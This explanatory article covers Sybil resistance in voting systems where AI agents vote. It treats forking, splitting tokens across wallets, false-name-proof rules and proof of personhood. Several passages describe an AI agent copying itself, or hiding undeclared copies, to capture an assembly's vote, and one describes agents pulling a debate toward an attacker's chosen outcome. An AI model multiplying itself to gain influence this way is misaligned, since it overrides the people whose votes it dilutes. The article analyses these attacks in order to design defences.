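# Sybil Resistance and Cluster Caps in Voting Systems with AI Agents

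## What it means to gain votes by splitting or copying

A voting system turns the choices of many participants into one decision. Most systems do this by counting votes, which is meaningful only if each registered voter is a separate party. In a Sybil attack, one entity gains influence by appearing as many participants. The name comes from *Sybil*, a case study of a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder, and became common in research on peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files and do work for one another. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, make the attack much easier because anyone who can run one copy can usually run twenty.

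Take an assembly of 20 members with one vote each, so that every member holds 5% of the total. One of them is an AI agent, and it forks: it starts new agents by copying itself, and the assembly gives each newcomer a vote. If k copies vote, counting the original, while the other 19 members stay as they were, the forking member's share of all votes is

k / (19 + k)

| Copies voting (k) | Share of the forking member | Share of each other member |
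|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 = 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5/24 = 20.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 10/29 = 34.5% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 20/39 = 51.3% | 2.6% |

The other members still have their votes, but the weight of each has fallen by almost half. With ten copies, the agent can block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. With 19, it ties with everyone else combined, and with 20, it wins every simple-majority vote alone. These figures assume that the copies vote as a bloc. If they disagreed, their source would have less power than its share of the votes suggests.

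### Douceur's argument

The obvious remedy is to admit each party only once, but *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a system can do little to enforce this on its own. The paper distinguishes entities, the parties that exist, from identities, the names under which they appear. An identity can be as simple as a fingerprint computed from a cryptographic key. Nobody else can forge that fingerprint, but one entity can make any number of keys. The other parties see only messages, from which they have to work out how many entities are sending them.

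Participants can learn about a newcomer from a trusted agency, from their own tests, or from the word of others they have already admitted. Douceur assumes there is no trusted agency and proves four results about the other two sources.

Two identities can show that they belong to different entities only by doing something together that one entity could not do alone. The assembly might therefore send every applicant a computational puzzle with a time limit. But an applicant with ρ times the computing power of the weakest applicant the assembly wants to admit can solve ρ puzzles in that time and present ρ identities, so a member with 20 times the minimum gets 20 votes. Even this limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If the assembly tests applicants one after another, a single machine can solve puzzles for any number of identities in turn. The assembly can partly avoid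 this problem by testing storage instead. It can fill an applicant's disk with random data and keep asking for excerpts, but this leaves the applicant little disk space for anything else.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. Suppose the assembly admits anyone for whom three members vouch. Three colluding members can then vouch for any number of invented identities. One member with four times the minimum resources can do the same, because it can first pass the tests under three names. If the honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest possible attacker can gain six identities with enough vouchers each, by dividing the 19 honest members into six groups of at least three and showing each group a different name at a different time.

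According to Douceur, a system escapes these results only if all entities have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities simultaneously, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty entities in the whole system. He proves the four results, but his claim that large distributed networks cannot realistically meet these conditions is a judgement. It seems sound for any assembly that strangers can join over the internet, but it does not apply to twenty people who meet in a room and can count heads.

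A guarantee therefore needs an authority in practice, but having one is not enough. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for the authority to ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity. Proof of personhood, a credential meant to be issued only once to each person, is one attempt to do this. Some systems also rely on an authority without acknowledging it. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage network that named its computers partly by their internet addresses and so depended on the body that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for a newer version of the address system would have removed much of that protection, although its designers were not targeting CFS.

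### Copies, forks and the people behind them

Douceur's attacker needs some resource to create each identity, but AI agents require very little. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of a new agent identity near zero and notes that one adversary can use a program to start thousands of agents. The design gives newcomers a minimal weight, which helps against a handful of them but not against a crowd. In the assembly, if a newcomer's vote counted for one hundredth of a full vote, 1,900 newcomers would match the 19 other members.

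Forked agents also differ from the fake accounts used in older attacks. A person with 20 accounts on a forum has to invent 19 people, whereas an agent that forks produces 20 working programs, each able to hold its own conversation and sign with its own key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses the term "Sybil swarm" for many distinct agent identities that are individually valid. Checking that each participant is genuine does little against such a swarm. It is more useful to know who decides how each agent acts and where the agent came from.

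The person, organisation or agent that makes those decisions is the agent's controller. An agent's lineage is the record of the agents or models it was copied or trained from. A technical description of an agent can omit the controller and much of the lineage. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines an agent on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) by an identifier, a set of keys, a list of capabilities, a reference to the underlying AI model, and a level of autonomy. Twenty forks could have different identifiers and keys but match on the other three items. None of the items identifies a controller, and the model reference gives only part of the lineage.

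| Kind | What it is | Same controller? | Same lineage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Same model, memory and instructions | Yes, unless another party runs the copy | Yes |
| Forks with separate memories | Copies that have since had different experiences | At first, but control can pass to others | Yes |
| Fine-tuned descendants | New models made by further training of an old one | Often not | Yes |
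| Sub-agents | Agents that another agent starts for part of its task | Yes, while the parent directs them | Only if they use the same model |
| Many accounts of one operator | Any mixture of agents under one person or firm | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Unrelated agents | Separately trained models with separate operators | No | No |

An agent's controller can change overnight, even though its lineage is fixed. An owner can sell a fork, and an attacker can take over someone else's agent, which gives the attacker another vote without any copying. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts takeovers as Sybil attacks too, and cites work by Cui and Du on debates among agents, in which a controlled minority injects confident reasoning and pulls the rest towards a consensus that the attacker chose. Calling this persuasion a Sybil attack stretches the definition, because an agent that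 changes its vote after hearing a bad argument still has the same controller. A rule that merged all the agents a persuasive speaker had won over would penalize ordinary debate.

Public records often suggest who controls an agent without proving it. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, and each registration belongs to a wallet, an address that holds digital assets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced one account associated with the platform Nookplot that had received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them on to distinct addresses. A rule that treated the original account as the controller would merge thousands of agents that may have separate owners, while one that treated each final address as a separate owner would miss anyone who holds several.

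Behaviour can also leave it unclear whether one person runs several accounts. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found four accounts that together wrote 32% of the comments in the initial data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li says could mean there were several operators, or one who varied the text on purpose.

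### Fairness between controllers and accuracy of judgements

There are two separate reasons to limit multiplied votes, and they do not always recommend the same rule.

One problem with gaining votes by splitting or copying is unfairness. When members vote on how to divide a budget, each vote expresses an interest. A controller with 20 agents in the assembly has its interest counted 20 times, though the decision affects no more parties than it would if the controller had one agent. The limit should therefore apply to each controller's total voting weight, whether its agents are copies of one another or come from 20 different companies. This leaves open whether a fork that has developed independently acquires its own interests, and with them a claim to a vote.

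The other reason is accuracy. Some votes are judgements on a question with a right answer, such as whether a piece of software contains a serious flaw. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, Karim proposed a system along these lines, now called Cybergov, for voting on proposals in the Polkadot blockchain network. Three language models read each proposal, and the system votes for or against only if at least two of them agree. *Cybergov V0* explains that if each model is right more than half the time and the models judge independently, their majority is right more often than any one of them. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of three is right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If the three are copies that always give the same answer, their majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't improve it.

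Copies make the assembly less accurate, even when no one intends harm. Nineteen members who judge independently and are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 81% of the time. If an agent of the same accuracy joins with 20 identical votes, the assembly is right only 60% of the time, because the agent's votes always outnumber the other 19.

Suppose one company runs 20 agents on separately trained models, and each agent examines the evidence for itself. Fairness between controllers would mean giving the company one vote. On a factual question, that would discard useful opinions, provided the company lets its agents report what they find. Rule-makers can rarely check whether it does, so they have reason to be wary of giving the company more than one vote, even where that is right in principle.

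The reverse case, in which many people use agents built on the same model, may turn out to be more common. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that people use personal AI agents to vote for them in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote through software on a blockchain. NFT News Today's *AI Stewards* (2026) describes the plan as a way to help people take part while keeping their own influence. If 20 people with different interests chose such agents, it would be fair to count 20 votes, and a limit based on lineage would take votes from people for choosing popular software. But on a question of fact, the 20 agents might share a blind spot, and their agreement would then provide much less information than 20 separate judgements.

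*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) puts two dangers in one class of attack. An attacker can start seemingly independent agents until they make up a quorum, the weight of approval that a decision needs, or a single compromise can affect many voters at once. The paper's remedies include diversity of operators and diversity of implementations. An electorate can easily meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

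Real votes often mix interests and judgements, which makes it harder to choose a rule. A vote on a grant proposal, for example, depends on both what members want and whether the project will work. Cybergov mixes the two as well, because Karim's design gives one model the goal of putting Polkadot's long-term growth first, another the goal of looking after the treasury and developer activity, and another the goal of guarding security and decentralisation. The probability argument for using three models assumes that they all answer the same question, but models with different goals are partly judging a shared question and partly representing different interests.

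### Where AI agents vote or are counted today

Formal votes by AI agents are still uncommon. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, of which 750 had a usable description. Only 91 of those mentioned governance, a DAO, voting or proposals, and 10 described agents as participants in governance. Cybergov has actually voted on Polkadot, using voting tokens delegated by the Web3 Foundation. Its delegation round had 12 delegates and ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*. The delegation went to a single account, so running three models instead of one brought Cybergov no additional votes.

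Systems that only count agents or average their ratings are far larger. A rating works much like a vote, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent that holds four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth. The ERC-8004 software blocks an agent's registered owner or operator from rating that agent, but they can still do so from a second wallet. By 13 May 2026, the standard had 173,473 registrations across Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour. Without the flagged reviews, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had no valid feedback left. The flags are inferred from patterns and do not prove that the same party controls the reviewers. Coordination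 is plausible, though, because fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, lets agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts, and its feed can rank posts by score. Wiz, a cloud security firm, found the platform's database unprotected. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, gives the best-known figure for agents per human owner, which is 88, based on 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners. Registration had no rate limit, so a simple loop could have added millions more agents.

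Fortune (2026) and Li both took the figure from Wiz, so it rests on a single measurement, though a first-hand one, since Wiz read the table of owners. The figure is also narrower than the headlines suggested. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that linking an agent to a human operator is optional, so some of the 1.5 million may have had no recorded owner, in which case the true average number of agents per recorded owner would be lower. Each owner is an account, and one person can open several. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted only 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October 2026, about 12% of the registered total.

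Dilution also depends on how the agents were spread among owners, which an average of 88 doesn't show. If every member of the assembly ran 88 voting agents, each would still hold 5% of the votes. If only one member did so and the others had one vote each, that member would hold 88 of the 107 votes, or 82%.

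## How much splitting gains under different voting rules

The assembly member that forked gained votes because each copy got its own vote. Many voting systems instead tie votes to something an agent cannot copy, usually tokens, the units of a digital currency. An agent that forks still has only its original tokens to divide among the copies. Whether it gains votes by spreading those tokens over many wallets depends on how the system turns tokens into votes.

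Suppose a wallet with w tokens casts f(w) votes. A member who spreads w tokens evenly over n wallets casts n × f(w/n) votes instead of f(w).

### Linear, concave and convex weights

Most DAOs use a linear rule, f(w) = w. Splitting w tokens evenly across n wallets gains nothing under this rule, because n × (w/n) = w. Under a concave rule, each additional token in a wallet adds fewer votes than the one before, so splitting increases the total votes. Under a convex rule, each additional token adds more votes than the one before, so splitting reduces the total.

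The best-known concave rule is quadratic voting. In its original form, voters buy votes from a budget of credits, and V votes cost V² credits. Applied to tokens, this means that a wallet with w tokens casts √w votes. Its supporters like it because a member with 100 times as many tokens as another gets only ten times as many votes. But a member who splits w tokens over n wallets gets

n × √(w/n) = √(n² × w/n) = √(nw)

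so splitting multiplies its votes by √n. With 100 tokens, it casts 10 votes from one wallet and about 44.7 from 20 wallets.

The table applies several rules to the assembly. All 20 members have 100 tokens, and one of them spreads its tokens over 20 wallets.

| Votes per wallet | Votes from one wallet | Votes from 20 wallets | Share of all votes after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, whatever it holds | 1 | 20 | 51.3% |
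| Fourth root of tokens | 3.2 | 29.9 | 33.2% |
| Logarithm, ln(w + 1) | 4.6 | 35.8 | 29.0% |
| Square root (quadratic voting) | 10 | 44.7 | 19.1% |
| Linear | 100 | 100 | 5% |
| Square of tokens | 10,000 | 500 | 0.3% |

Splitting gains the most under one vote per wallet, because tokens beyond the first fraction in a wallet add no votes. Quadratic voting limits the gain better when the member uses 20 wallets, but if wallets are free, the member can open more. With 361 wallets, the member would tie with the other 19 members combined.

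Squaring each wallet's tokens greatly reduces the votes of anyone who splits, but it also rewards merging. Suppose twenty members hold 100 tokens each. If ten of them pool their tokens in one wallet, they get 1,000,000 votes while the other ten get 100,000 between them, so half the tokens carry 91% of the votes. People may hesitate to pool their tokens because someone has to hold the key, but a controller with ten agents doesn't have that problem. Only a linear rule removes the gain from both splitting and merging.

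Even a linear rule can reward splitting when members receive delegated votes. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (Gersbach, Schneider and Shahkar, 2024) models token holders who know nothing about the voters' preferences and therefore delegate to a voter at random. Suppose such holders delegate 2,000 tokens to the assembly in small amounts. A member with one wallet can expect 100 of them, which leaves its share at 5%. If it spreads its own 100 tokens over 20 wallets, it can expect 20/39 of the delegated tokens, or about 1,026, and its share of the total rises to 28%.

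Gersbach and colleagues warn that a Sybil attacker can gain a majority of the voting weight in this way, and advise banning delegation where that could happen. The danger depends on delegators choosing blindly. If they pick voters they know, twenty unknown wallets should attract few delegations.

### What fees and minimum balances change

Designers of blockchain voting have long known that splitting tokens across wallets defeats square-root voting. Some hoped that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive in practice. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of an attacker who has *a* tokens to spend and wants as many votes as possible. The attacker pays a one-off cost *p* to set up the attack, then a cost *s* to move tokens into each wallet and a cost *v* to vote from it. The cost per wallet is therefore *c* = *s* + *v*. The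 system may also require each wallet to hold at least *m* tokens.

Their even-split lemma settles how the attacker should divide its tokens. Under a concave rule, a token moved from a fuller wallet to an emptier one adds at least as many votes as it takes away. For any given number of wallets, equal balances are therefore best. With n wallets, each holds

x = (a − p)/n − c

which means that the attacker can afford n = (a − p)/(x + c) wallets. Since each casts f(x) votes, the total is

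(a − p) × f(x)/(x + c)

The fraction is the number of votes per token spent, and the attacker picks the balance x that makes it as large as possible. Bennett and colleagues call the largest value κ:

κ = sup f(x)/(x + c), over all x ≥ m

(The supremum, sup, is the maximum or, if there is no maximum, the smallest upper bound.) The attacker can never get more than κ(a − p) votes. If some balance attains κ, the total approaches this limit as the budget grows, with a gap remaining only because wallets come in whole numbers. κ doesn't depend on the budget, so an attacker with twice as much to spend gets about twice as many votes, as under a linear rule. Concave rules were meant to prevent this.

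For quadratic voting, √x/(x + c) is largest when x = c. Each wallet then holds exactly as much as it costs to run, and the attacker's votes come to

(a − p)/(2√c)

If p is zero and each wallet costs one token, a member with 100 tokens does best with 50 wallets of one token each, which cast 50 votes.

The other 19 members of the assembly cast 190 votes from single wallets. To tie with them, a member who splits needs 380 tokens, while a member with one wallet needs about 36,100. Under a linear rule, where each token counts as one vote, either member would need 1,900. So in this example, capturing the assembly takes a fifth as many tokens under quadratic voting as under the linear rule. Quadratic voting still reduces the weight of honest members with large holdings, but an attacker can avoid the reduction by splitting.

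Higher fees make the attack more expensive. If the fee per wallet rises from one token to four, κ halves and the attacker needs 760 tokens to tie. At 25 tokens per wallet, the attacker needs 1,900, the same as under the linear rule. That result holds only if the honest members still cast 190 votes after each pays the 25-token fee, which is a quarter of what each owns.

A minimum balance works similarly. If the minimum, m, is higher than c, an attacker under quadratic voting does best by putting exactly m in each wallet, and κ becomes √m/(m + c). With a minimum of 25 tokens and a cost of one token per wallet, the attacker can tie with 38 wallets at 26 tokens each, or 988 tokens in all.

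Neither measure changes how votes grow with the budget. The attacker pays the fee and meets the minimum once per wallet, and the number of wallets it can afford grows in proportion to its budget. Bennett and colleagues show that the problem is not limited to concave rules. If a wallet with m tokens gets any votes, an attacker with a tokens can fill ⌊a/m⌋ such wallets (a/m, rounded down) and get f(m) votes from each. Adding a fixed fee per wallet only makes each wallet more expensive.

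Their theorem is about large budgets, but fees can stop small attackers altogether. Under quadratic voting with no set-up cost, a second wallet increases a member's total votes only if the budget is more than three times the cost per wallet. At a cost of 34 tokens, a member with 100 tokens would get 8 votes from two wallets and 8.1 from one. A fee this high might protect a small club whose members all have similar holdings, but it would do little in a DAO where some holders have a million times as many tokens as others.

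A fee that rose with each additional wallet could restore slower growth, but the system would need an identity check, such as proof of personhood, to detect which wallets belong to the same party. Refundable deposits tie up the attacker's money without using it up. Giving more weight to tokens held for longer mainly hinders attackers in a hurry, because a patient one can fill its wallets months in advance.

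### Fifty DAO votes under other rules

Bennett and colleagues estimated what the attack would cost in practice, using the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs (ENS, Compound, Uniswap, Arbitrum and ZKsync). For each proposal, they calculated the total votes the actual participants would have cast under several rules, and then how much an attacker would have had to spend to match that total. They used token prices and transaction fees from around the time of each proposal and set the one-off cost p to zero. The table gives the average cost for each DAO.

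| DAO | Linear | Quadratic | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $1,300 |

On Uniswap, the attack is 4,039 times cheaper under quadratic voting than under a linear rule. The smallest reduction is 1,172-fold, on ZKsync. The attack costs so little because the attacker splits the tokens across wallets. An attacker who kept the same $74,900 in a single wallet would get only about 1/259 of the votes needed on Uniswap. A fourth-root rule, which is meant to restrain large holders more than quadratic voting does, makes the attack even cheaper.

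The calculation assumes that honest holders vote exactly as they did. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack might bring out more voters and raise the cost. Holders typically vote only about 5% of a DAO's circulating tokens, so turnout could grow. But the attacker's cost rises only in proportion to the opposing votes, so if the honest votes on Uniswap grew twentyfold, the attack would cost about $1.5 million, still a two-hundredth of the linear figure.

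The calculation also assumes that honest holders do not split, but large holders would have a strong incentive to split if a DAO adopted quadratic voting. If everyone split optimally, each holder's votes would again be roughly proportional to their tokens, and the attacker would lose its advantage. The DAO would then effectively have a linear rule, but its members would spend much of their money on fees, and small holders, who cannot afford to split, would be at a disadvantage.

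### One vote each, with free identities

The assembly counts members, who have no tokens to divide. It could keep one vote per member and look for a voting rule that makes extra votes useless. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting under several identities, whatever the other voters do. Simple majority is not false-name-proof, because a member on the losing side can always add votes until that side wins.

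Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which voting rules, including those that use chance, are false-name-proof and meet three other conditions. The rule must be anonymous, so that it doesn't matter who cast which vote. It must be neutral, so that it treats all alternatives alike. It must also satisfy participation, so that nobody does better by not voting.

With two alternatives, A and B, the best the assembly can do under these demands is to choose an alternative that everyone supports and toss a coin whenever voters disagree. Once each alternative has at least one supporter, further votes for A cannot change its chance of winning. If they raised it, a supporter of A would gain by casting extra votes under false names, and if they lowered it, some supporters of A would do better not to vote. The same is true of B. A result of 19 to 1 must therefore be treated the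 same as 1 to 1, and a neutral rule can only settle a 1-to-1 tie by tossing a coin.

Conitzer proves that with three or more alternatives, every rule that meets his requirements has the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an alternative at random. Otherwise it draws two alternatives at random. If all voters prefer the same one, it wins, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides. Even a unanimous favourite can lose because it may not be drawn, so it wins at most two times out of three with three alternatives and at most one time out of five with ten.

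Conitzer's definition covers all extra votes, including ones that differ from the voter's own. Forks of the same agent will often cast identical votes, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study a weaker requirement that nobody gains by repeating the same vote. By the same reasoning as before, if a rule meets this requirement without using chance, an extra identical ballot can never change the result, so the result can depend on which ballots appear but not on how many there are of each. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no such rule can also be neutral when voters may rank the alternatives in any order. For example, one ballot for A and one for B create a symmetrical situation, in which a rule that doesn't use chance has to favour one side.

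A group that gives up neutrality can give every voter a veto, for example by adopting a proposal only if everyone who votes supports it and otherwise keeping the status quo. Twenty copies of an agent then have no more blocking power than one, but a single agent can already block every proposal.

Something similar is possible when members choose a set of items, such as which of ten grants to fund, if their preferences are separable. This means that adding a grant to any set improves the set exactly when the voter thinks the grant is good on its own. Fioravanti and Massó, whose result Bonifacio and Fioravanti build on, studied rules that let every set of grants win and let nobody gain by misreporting their preferences or repeating a vote. They showed that, with separable preferences, each grant must pass either with a single vote or only with everyone's. Requiring eight votes out of 20, for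 example, wouldn't work because copies could supply the missing votes.

A member who thinks two grants are good separately but wasteful together has non-separable preferences. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that if voters may have any preferences over sets of grants, no deterministic rule can meet all of these conditions: no voter gains by voting more than once or by abstaining, the rule treats all grants alike, every set can win, and the outcome depends only on each voter's favourite set. The conditions are incompatible even if only one non-separable preference is allowed alongside all the separable ones.

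### One vote each, with costly identities

These results assume that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found that a small cost can change the results greatly. In their model, a voter's first vote is free and each further vote costs c. A voter gets 1 if their preferred alternative wins and 0 if it loses, so c = 0.05 means an extra vote costs a twentieth of what winning is worth.

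For two alternatives, they identify the best rule that is neutral, satisfies participation and never makes extra votes profitable. If everyone agrees, their choice wins. If A leads and both alternatives have votes, A wins with probability

min{1, ½ + c × (votes for A − votes for B)}

Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, the vote's cost as a share of the value of winning, so adding votes brings no net gain. With c = 0.05, a 12 to 8 result in the assembly gives the leading side a 70% chance of winning, and a lead of ten or more votes makes it certain to win. If c is at least 0.5, the rule is the same as simple majority.

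Wagman and Conitzer prove that this rule's chance of picking the true majority's choice approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. The rule uses randomness only when the lead is below 1/(2c), and leads that small become rare in a large electorate.

For AI agents, though, c may be very small. Suppose a new identity costs five cents and a member would gain $100 from winning. Then c is 0.0005, and a side needs a lead of 1,000 votes to be certain of winning. In the assembly, a side that led by 19 to 1 would have a 50.9% chance of winning. The rule also has to use the lowest cost that any voter might face, so one member who can create identities cheaply makes the outcome more random for everybody.

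Nor does the rule withstand voters who share their costs. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. If both supporters of A cast one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them gains 0.3 and pays 0.15. To prevent this, Wagman and Conitzer reduce the effect of each vote according to how many supporters could share its cost. If A leads and both sides have votes, its chance of winning is then

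min{1, ½ + Σ c/k}, with k running from the votes for B up to the votes for A minus one

At c = 0.05, a result of 12 to 8 now gives the leading side only a 52% chance of winning, and 19 to 1 gives it 67%. A larger electorate doesn't solve the problem this time. If c is 0.1 and each voter independently prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds, this rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in the limit of a large electorate. The model counts forks with the same controller as one voter, so the cost-sharing problem concerns separate members who want the same outcome. Agents that can make binding agreements with one another may find it easier than people do to share costs.

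In the 2008 model, every additional identity costs the same. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, extend the two-alternative rule to other cost patterns. If each new identity costs at least as much as the one before, the original rule still holds, with c as the cost of the first extra identity. If each costs less than the one before, as is likely for someone who writes a script once and then runs it repeatedly, the rule must use total costs. Let C(t) be the cost of having t identities. When A leads without being certain to win, its chance of winning is ½ + C(votes for A) − C(votes for B), provided that A would still not be certain to win if B had only one vote.

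Suppose the first extra identity costs 0.1, because the attacker has to write the script, and each one after that costs 0.001. The leading side then wins a 12 to 8 vote with a probability of only 50.4%, because the last four votes would have cost a manipulator just 0.004. The setup cost therefore gives hardly any protection when both sides have many votes.

The 2008 paper also gives a best rule for three alternatives, under stronger assumptions. Voters care only about whether their favourite wins, and every alternative gets at least one vote. The first assumption excludes many real decisions, in which members much prefer their second choice to their third. Under the three-alternative rule, with c = 0.05 and votes of 12, 6 and 2, the leader has about a 73% chance of winning, the second alternative has 27% and the third never wins. Wagman and Conitzer found no general formula for four or more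 alternatives. They give an upper limit on the leading alternative's chance of winning and a method for computing a good rule by linear programming. To use the method, the user must first fix the cost, the largest possible number of votes for each alternative and the likelihood of each result.

### Dividing a vote at a fork

The assembly could keep its rule for picking a winner and instead divide a forking member's voting weight among its copies. Tokens resist forking in the same way, since copies have to share them.

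*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) develops this idea for budgets and permissions. In its example, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. Each passes every check on its own, so a system that checks them separately gives each the parent's full allowance, and together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang mention that approval weight can multiply in the same way, but their protocol does not cover voting.

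Under the protocol, a central ledger retires the parent and activates its children in a single step, so that a crash partway through can't leave parent and children all able to act at once. The children's allowances can't total more than the parent had left. A permission that cannot be divided goes to at most one child. An agent restored from an old backup counts as a new generation and doesn't recover anything its lineage has already spent.

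The same rule is easy to state for votes. If a parent has weight W and its children have weights w₁ to wₙ, then

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ W

The same rule applies when the children fork, so a member's living descendants together never have more than its original weight. In the assembly, 20 copies that replace one member get a twentieth of a vote each, and together they still have 1/20 of the total weight. This is an exact dilution bound, an upper limit on the share of total weight that an entity can gain by splitting. It holds for any number of forks, and the assembly doesn't need to judge how similar the copies are.

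If votes depend on tokens, the assembly has to calculate a member's votes first and then divide them among the member's forks. Suppose it uses quadratic voting and a member with 100 tokens gives five to each of 20 declared forks. If the assembly takes the square root for each fork, the forks get 44.7 votes in total, the same as any 20 wallets with five tokens each. To keep the total at the 10 votes the member would have without forks, it has to take the square root of the original 100 tokens and give each fork half a vote.

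All this depends on the assembly knowing about every fork. Zhu and Wang list complete records of descent among the assumptions behind their proofs, and they require that a new line of agents get its allowance from a party the agent asking for it doesn't control. If the assembly gives every newcomer a full vote, an agent can avoid the rule by having its copies register as strangers. If u of them do so, the share of all votes that the member and its copies hold is

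(1 + u)/(20 + u)

One undeclared copy raises the member's share from 5% to 9.5%, and five raise it to 24%. With 19, the share is 51.3%, the same as it would have been without any rule for forks. As the number of undeclared copies, u, grows, the share approaches 100%, so there is no dilution bound.

Giving newcomers less weight slows this growth, but enough undeclared copies can still outvote everyone else. In *Deliberative Curation*, false identities start at the lowest level. To rise, they need either good contributions, as judged by reviewers the attacker doesn't control, or the trust of agents the system approved at the start.

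The rule for declared forks also gives members more reason to hide their forks. A declared copy takes its weight from its parent, while an undeclared one adds a newcomer's weight to the family's total. Members who fork for ordinary reasons, such as getting more work done, lose nothing by declaring their copies, but those who want more votes gain by hiding them.

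## Checking identity: persons, operators and registered agents

Dividing a member's vote among its forks fails if the forks can register as unrelated members, so the assembly needs a way to tell whether it has already admitted an applicant under another name. An identity check does this by tying each vote to something the voter has only one of, such as a body or a legal identity.

### From many accounts to one voter

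Suppose the assembly admits only people, and one of them opens 20 accounts. At enrolment, each applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the applicant gives evidence of who they are to an issuer, the organisation that runs the check. The issuer tests for uniqueness by comparing the evidence with that of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, it issues a credential by adding a scrambled version of the secret number to a public list.

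When a vote opens, the member's phone computes a tag:

tag = H(secret, name of the vote)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can reverse in practice. The phone sends the ballot with the tag and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag comes from a secret on the list without revealing which one. The assembly counts only one ballot per tag, and if the member votes from all 20 accounts, those ballots carry the same tag. The next vote has a different name and therefore a different tag, so nobody can link a member's ballots across votes.

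The same method works for agents that vote with their owner's credential. Twenty forks would produce one tag, and the owner's share would stay at 1/20. But this relies on the issuer giving each person only one credential, and on that person keeping control of the secret.

### Testing whether a person is new

Biometric schemes compare bodies. The largest is World ID, from World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the system turns the scan into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone enrolled. Errors add up in such comparisons. If the scans of two different people match with probability p, and N people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is about

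1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With an error rate of one in a million and a million people enrolled, the system would turn away 63% of genuine newcomers. At one in a billion, it would turn away 0.1%.

An issuer can instead rely on government documents, since states already try to give each citizen one identity. The issuer has to compare people as well as document numbers, because someone with two nationalities can hold two passports. A state that wanted extra votes could also print documents for people who don't exist.

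Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman's *Compressed to 0* describes how Proof of Humanity uses social vouching. An applicant submits a video and a refundable deposit, and at least one verified member has to vouch for them. For several days, any verified member can challenge the application and win the deposit if an online court agrees. This works only if somebody notices that two videos show the same person, and AI-generated video makes that harder.

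Other schemes test everyone at once, because a person can be in only one place at a time. At a pseudonym party, people gather at an agreed hour and each leaves with one token. Idena, a blockchain that launched in August 2019, applied the same idea online.

### The Idena experiment

Idena promised each person one vote and an equal reward. Ohlhaver and colleagues studied it up to a crisis in May 2022, using public records of transfers between accounts, as well as messages from people who ran groups of accounts. The study is not independent, because coauthors Nikulin and Berman own Idena tokens and Nikulin founded the project, although its main findings are unflattering to Idena.

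Every one to three weeks, all participants logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Participants had to pass several sessions in a row to gain full status and keep passing them to retain it. The study reports that no bots created accounts, and estimates from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people could maintain two accounts, or very rarely three. Image-reading AI has improved so much since 2022 that passing the same puzzles would now be weak evidence that a participant is human.

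Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked money by closing the account. A seller could keep a copy of the key and take the money after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

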